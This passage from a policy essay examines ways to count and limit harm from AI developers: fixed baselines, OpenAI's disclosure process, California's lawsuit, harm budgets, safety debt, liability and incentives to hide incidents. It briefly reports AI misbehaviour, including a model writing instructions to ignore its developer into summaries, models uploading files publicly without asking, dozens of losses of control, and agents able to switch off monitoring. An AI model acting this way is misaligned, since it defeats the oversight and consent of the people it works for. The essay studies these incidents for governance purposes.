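|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 105 |
| 10 | 163 | 105 |
| 20 | 265 | 105 |
| 30 | 432 | 105 |

Every company in the middle column can truthfully report that it added no more than 5%, though none would have approved a jump from 100 attacks to 432 in one step.

Added risk is also a poor guide to blame. Suppose two companies' models each give attackers everything they need for the same 50 attacks. Withdrawing either model alone would prevent none of them, so each company can show that its model adds no risk. But if neither model existed, none of the attacks would happen.

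The remedy is a fixed baseline. OpenAI partly uses one, because its threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) partly does too. It excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't itself a foundation model, the general kind of AI model that the law covers. A developer therefore can't exclude a risk on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same information.

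If one company ignores a fixed baseline, a careful competitor has to stay out of the market, and the public may end up using the worse product. The clauses exist for this reason, which is a sound one. But the numbers in the table rise because every company follows its own rule correctly. Better compliance therefore won't stop the rise, and someone has to set a limit for all the companies together.

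OpenAI's rules have also been changing. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements, notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. In an August 2026 statement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

### Deadlines, a lawsuit and a delay

Three events from the autumn of 2026 look like parts of the same story, but they bear on different decisions.

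OpenAI's new disclosure process mainly affects how much of the harm anyone can count. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company set out the process on September 16. Any employee can flag a suspected case of model misbehaviour. OpenAI will publish the case within six business days if it is ready to disclose, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving third parties, will take longer.

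Six business days would be a large improvement, since the oldest of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed that day dated from the previous October, about eleven months earlier. But the slow track covers cases where outsiders are most likely to have been harmed, and it would presumably have included the break-in at Hugging Face. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no common disclosure standard.

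The six incidents also show how loose the word "incident" is, since a different company could have reported two of them as 29. In one, a model summarizing its own work added instructions to ignore its developer, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. The other covers two occasions, in October and January, when models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is mostly about blame. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, a running total based on OpenAI's public reports would have included at most a third of the losses of control.

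Bonta asks the court for civil penalties, repayment of improperly obtained money and the surrender of profits, all for past conduct. He also asks for an order to end the alleged public nuisance. That order concerns future conduct, so the number of earlier incidents matters to it only as evidence that more will follow. Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes another demand about future conduct, in which a group of states wants OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it can show that it can test safely.

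Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in training, so that decision was about future harm alone. Anthropic would have had no reason to wait based on a recorded total, but might have had one based on an expected total.

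### A harm budget

A more direct way to use a total is to give each developer a *harm budget*, a fixed amount of harm after which releases must stop. Google's engineers manage reliability similarly. If a service must work 99.9% of the time, the other 0.1% is its *error budget*, and a team that uses it up stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again.

For AI, the obvious version of this rule, which freezes releases once the budget is used up, can increase harm. Suppose a regulator had given developer A a budget of 2,400 harms. A would have used it up at the end of the third quarter, just before releasing the version that cut its harm rate from 2 to 0.5 per million conversations. A freeze would have kept the old version in service for the fourth quarter's 800 million conversations, causing 1,600 harms instead of 400.

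The rule treats releasing a model as the same as using one, but harm comes from use, and some releases reduce harm. Under a sensible budget, the developer could keep shipping fixes and returning to safer versions, but could not add users or new abilities until the harm rate fell. In an extreme case, the developer would have to take the product offline. Even then, the regulator would have to consider what people would use instead.

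A budget that counts only recorded harm also does nothing about rare disasters, because almost none of it is used until one happens. The regulator could count expected harm instead. A release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming 10 million people would then use up 10,000 harms of the budget at launch. That would be a better rule if anyone could estimate the chance reliably, but developers would have a strong incentive to underestimate it. Comparing their forecasts with recorded harm helps only with common harms.

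Someone also has to choose the size of the budget. Gomez and colleagues point to the Bank of England, which makes financial firms set *impact tolerances*, the levels at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. They warn that without common standards, each AI developer will in effect set its own baseline. The people a company harms have little obvious reason to accept a budget the company sets for itself.

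### Safety debt

Keeping a record of unfinished safety work avoids some of these problems. Software engineers call work *technical debt* when putting it off will cause more trouble later. A 2026 proposal called *AI safety debt* applies the idea to safety work that a developer postpones, such as adding a missing test or fixing a known fault.

An unfixed fault is like a debt, with the number of harms it causes per day as the interest rate. To minimise the total, a team should divide each fault's daily harms by the days needed to fix it, and start with the fault that has the highest result. Suppose one fault causes 100 harms a day and takes 10 days to fix, and another causes 40 a day and takes 2. The results are 10 and 20, so the team should fix the second fault first. That order leads to 1,280 harms before both are fixed, compared with 1,480 for the reverse order.

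The sunk-harm objection doesn't apply to this ledger because the ledger is forward-looking. It would also record choices that incident counts and end-state scores don't show, such as launching with three known faults. Its record of what the developer knew, and when, would help people assign blame later.

The ledger's main weakness is that it can list only what somebody has noticed. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, and a ledger would have listed the missing test only if someone had thought of it. The amounts are also guesses, and nobody outside the company determines what is owed, as a bank does for a loan. A company could make its debt look smaller by lowering its estimates or deciding that some of the work was never necessary.

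Lawyers might also object, because a written list of known faults could help someone suing the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, drawing on the nuclear industry and other fields: thorough documentation can reduce a careful company's liability by proving that it took reasonable care. This is plausible for a developer that fixes the faults it records. But a developer that records a serious fault and ignores it for a year would probably be better off legally without a ledger, and a voluntary scheme would lose those companies.

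### Making developers pay

Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Nobody has to calculate an official total, because each victim brings a claim and the developer's payments add up. Early harm counts as much as later harm, so a developer can't cancel what it owes for a bad first year by releasing a good model afterwards.

In American law, negligence depends on what precautions were reasonable, and common practice is not a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio, although most tugboats had none. A radio cost little compared with the cargo that its absence put at risk. Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

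$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the chance of an accident without it and $L$ is the loss if one happens.

Whether a developer was negligent can depend on whether a court looks at one version or a series. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a fault that causes $300,000 of expected damage per version. For any one version, leaving the safeguard out looks reasonable. But if five successive versions would have the fault, the expected damage is $1.5 million, and the developer should have paid for the safeguard. A developer that considers each version separately can therefore be negligent over the whole series, even though each decision looks reasonable on its own.

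The EU abandoned a planned directive on AI liability in early 2025, but its revised Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. It covers software and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims won't have to prove negligence, and manufacturers can be liable for defects caused by their own updates.

Catastrophes are harder to handle, because no company could pay for one. In 1957, the US capped nuclear operators' liability at the most insurance the industry could get. Kierans and colleagues suggest using a cap to reward AI developers that obtain safety certification, but they note that a cap on liability doesn't limit the damage. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, an incident injured 11 people on average. If a developer had to pay for only the first 1,000 injuries in any incident, it would pay for an average of about 6 of those 11, so certification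 would have to make up for the missing incentive.

At the other extreme, many harms are too small or too hard to prove for anyone to sue over. A few weeks of bad advice may leave a person lonelier without giving them grounds to sue. Fines can cover these harms, but their size depends on what counts as a violation. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers, the penalties would total $5 billion.

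### How developers could game a total

Once a total has consequences, developers have a reason to keep the recorded total low, and the simplest way is to hide incidents. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $1 million in fines and lost business, and outsiders discover one in five hidden incidents. Hiding is then cheaper on average unless the penalty for a discovered incident is more than $5 million.

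A developer can also keep its total low by not looking for incidents. If two companies each have 100 incidents, and one detects 80 while the other detects 20, the company with the better monitoring will seem four times as dangerous. Gomez and colleagues observe that AI developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard early, and that they have the least incentive to report it. Kierans and colleagues describe how Japan's nuclear industry practised what researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

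Employees can make it riskier for companies to hide incidents. SB 53 extends legal protection to whistleblowers, and OpenAI's new process lets staff who want to disclose an incident appeal to senior leadership if someone overrules them. But senior leaders may have the most to lose from disclosure. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that recent firings at OpenAI show the danger of leaving oversight to the companies. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, so he isn't neutral, but the concern doesn't depend on what happened in those cases.

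Penalising reported incidents would also punish candour. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure that agents inside the company could switch off monitoring. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. However, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. If the penalties depend on what OpenAI concealed, other companies will have a reason to disclose more.

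International aviation rules call for investigating near misses without assigning blame, so that people will report them. An AI regulator could likewise use voluntary reports only to find faults, and base fines on random audits and on incidents that a company failed to report. Victims could still claim compensation.

A limit on total harm also penalizes developers for having more users. Suppose every developer is allowed 1,000 harms a year. A popular service with 2 billion conversations a year and 1 harm per million would exceed the limit, while a small one with 100 million conversations and 5 harms per million would reach only half of it. If the regulator shut the popular service and its users moved to the small one, those 2 billion conversations would cause 10,000 harms instead of 2,000. A limit on the harm rate avoids this, but it lets total harm grow without limit as use grows. A regulator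 probably needs the rate to decide who may operate, and the total to decide how much compensation, staff and outside scrutiny a company's products require.

Finally, a developer could restart the count by renaming its product. If the budget of 1,000 harms applied to each product, developer A could rename its service every quarter. Its four products would cause 800, 800, 800 and 400 harms, and all would pass, although A caused 2,800 in the year. Counting by model has the same weakness, since every retrained version could count as a new model.

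The count should therefore follow the company, much as penalty points follow a driver who buys a different car. Companies can change their names and structures too, and California had to name two OpenAI entities in its suit. SB 53 already accounts for this when measuring a developer's size by including its affiliates' revenue. A law could include affiliates' incidents in the same way.
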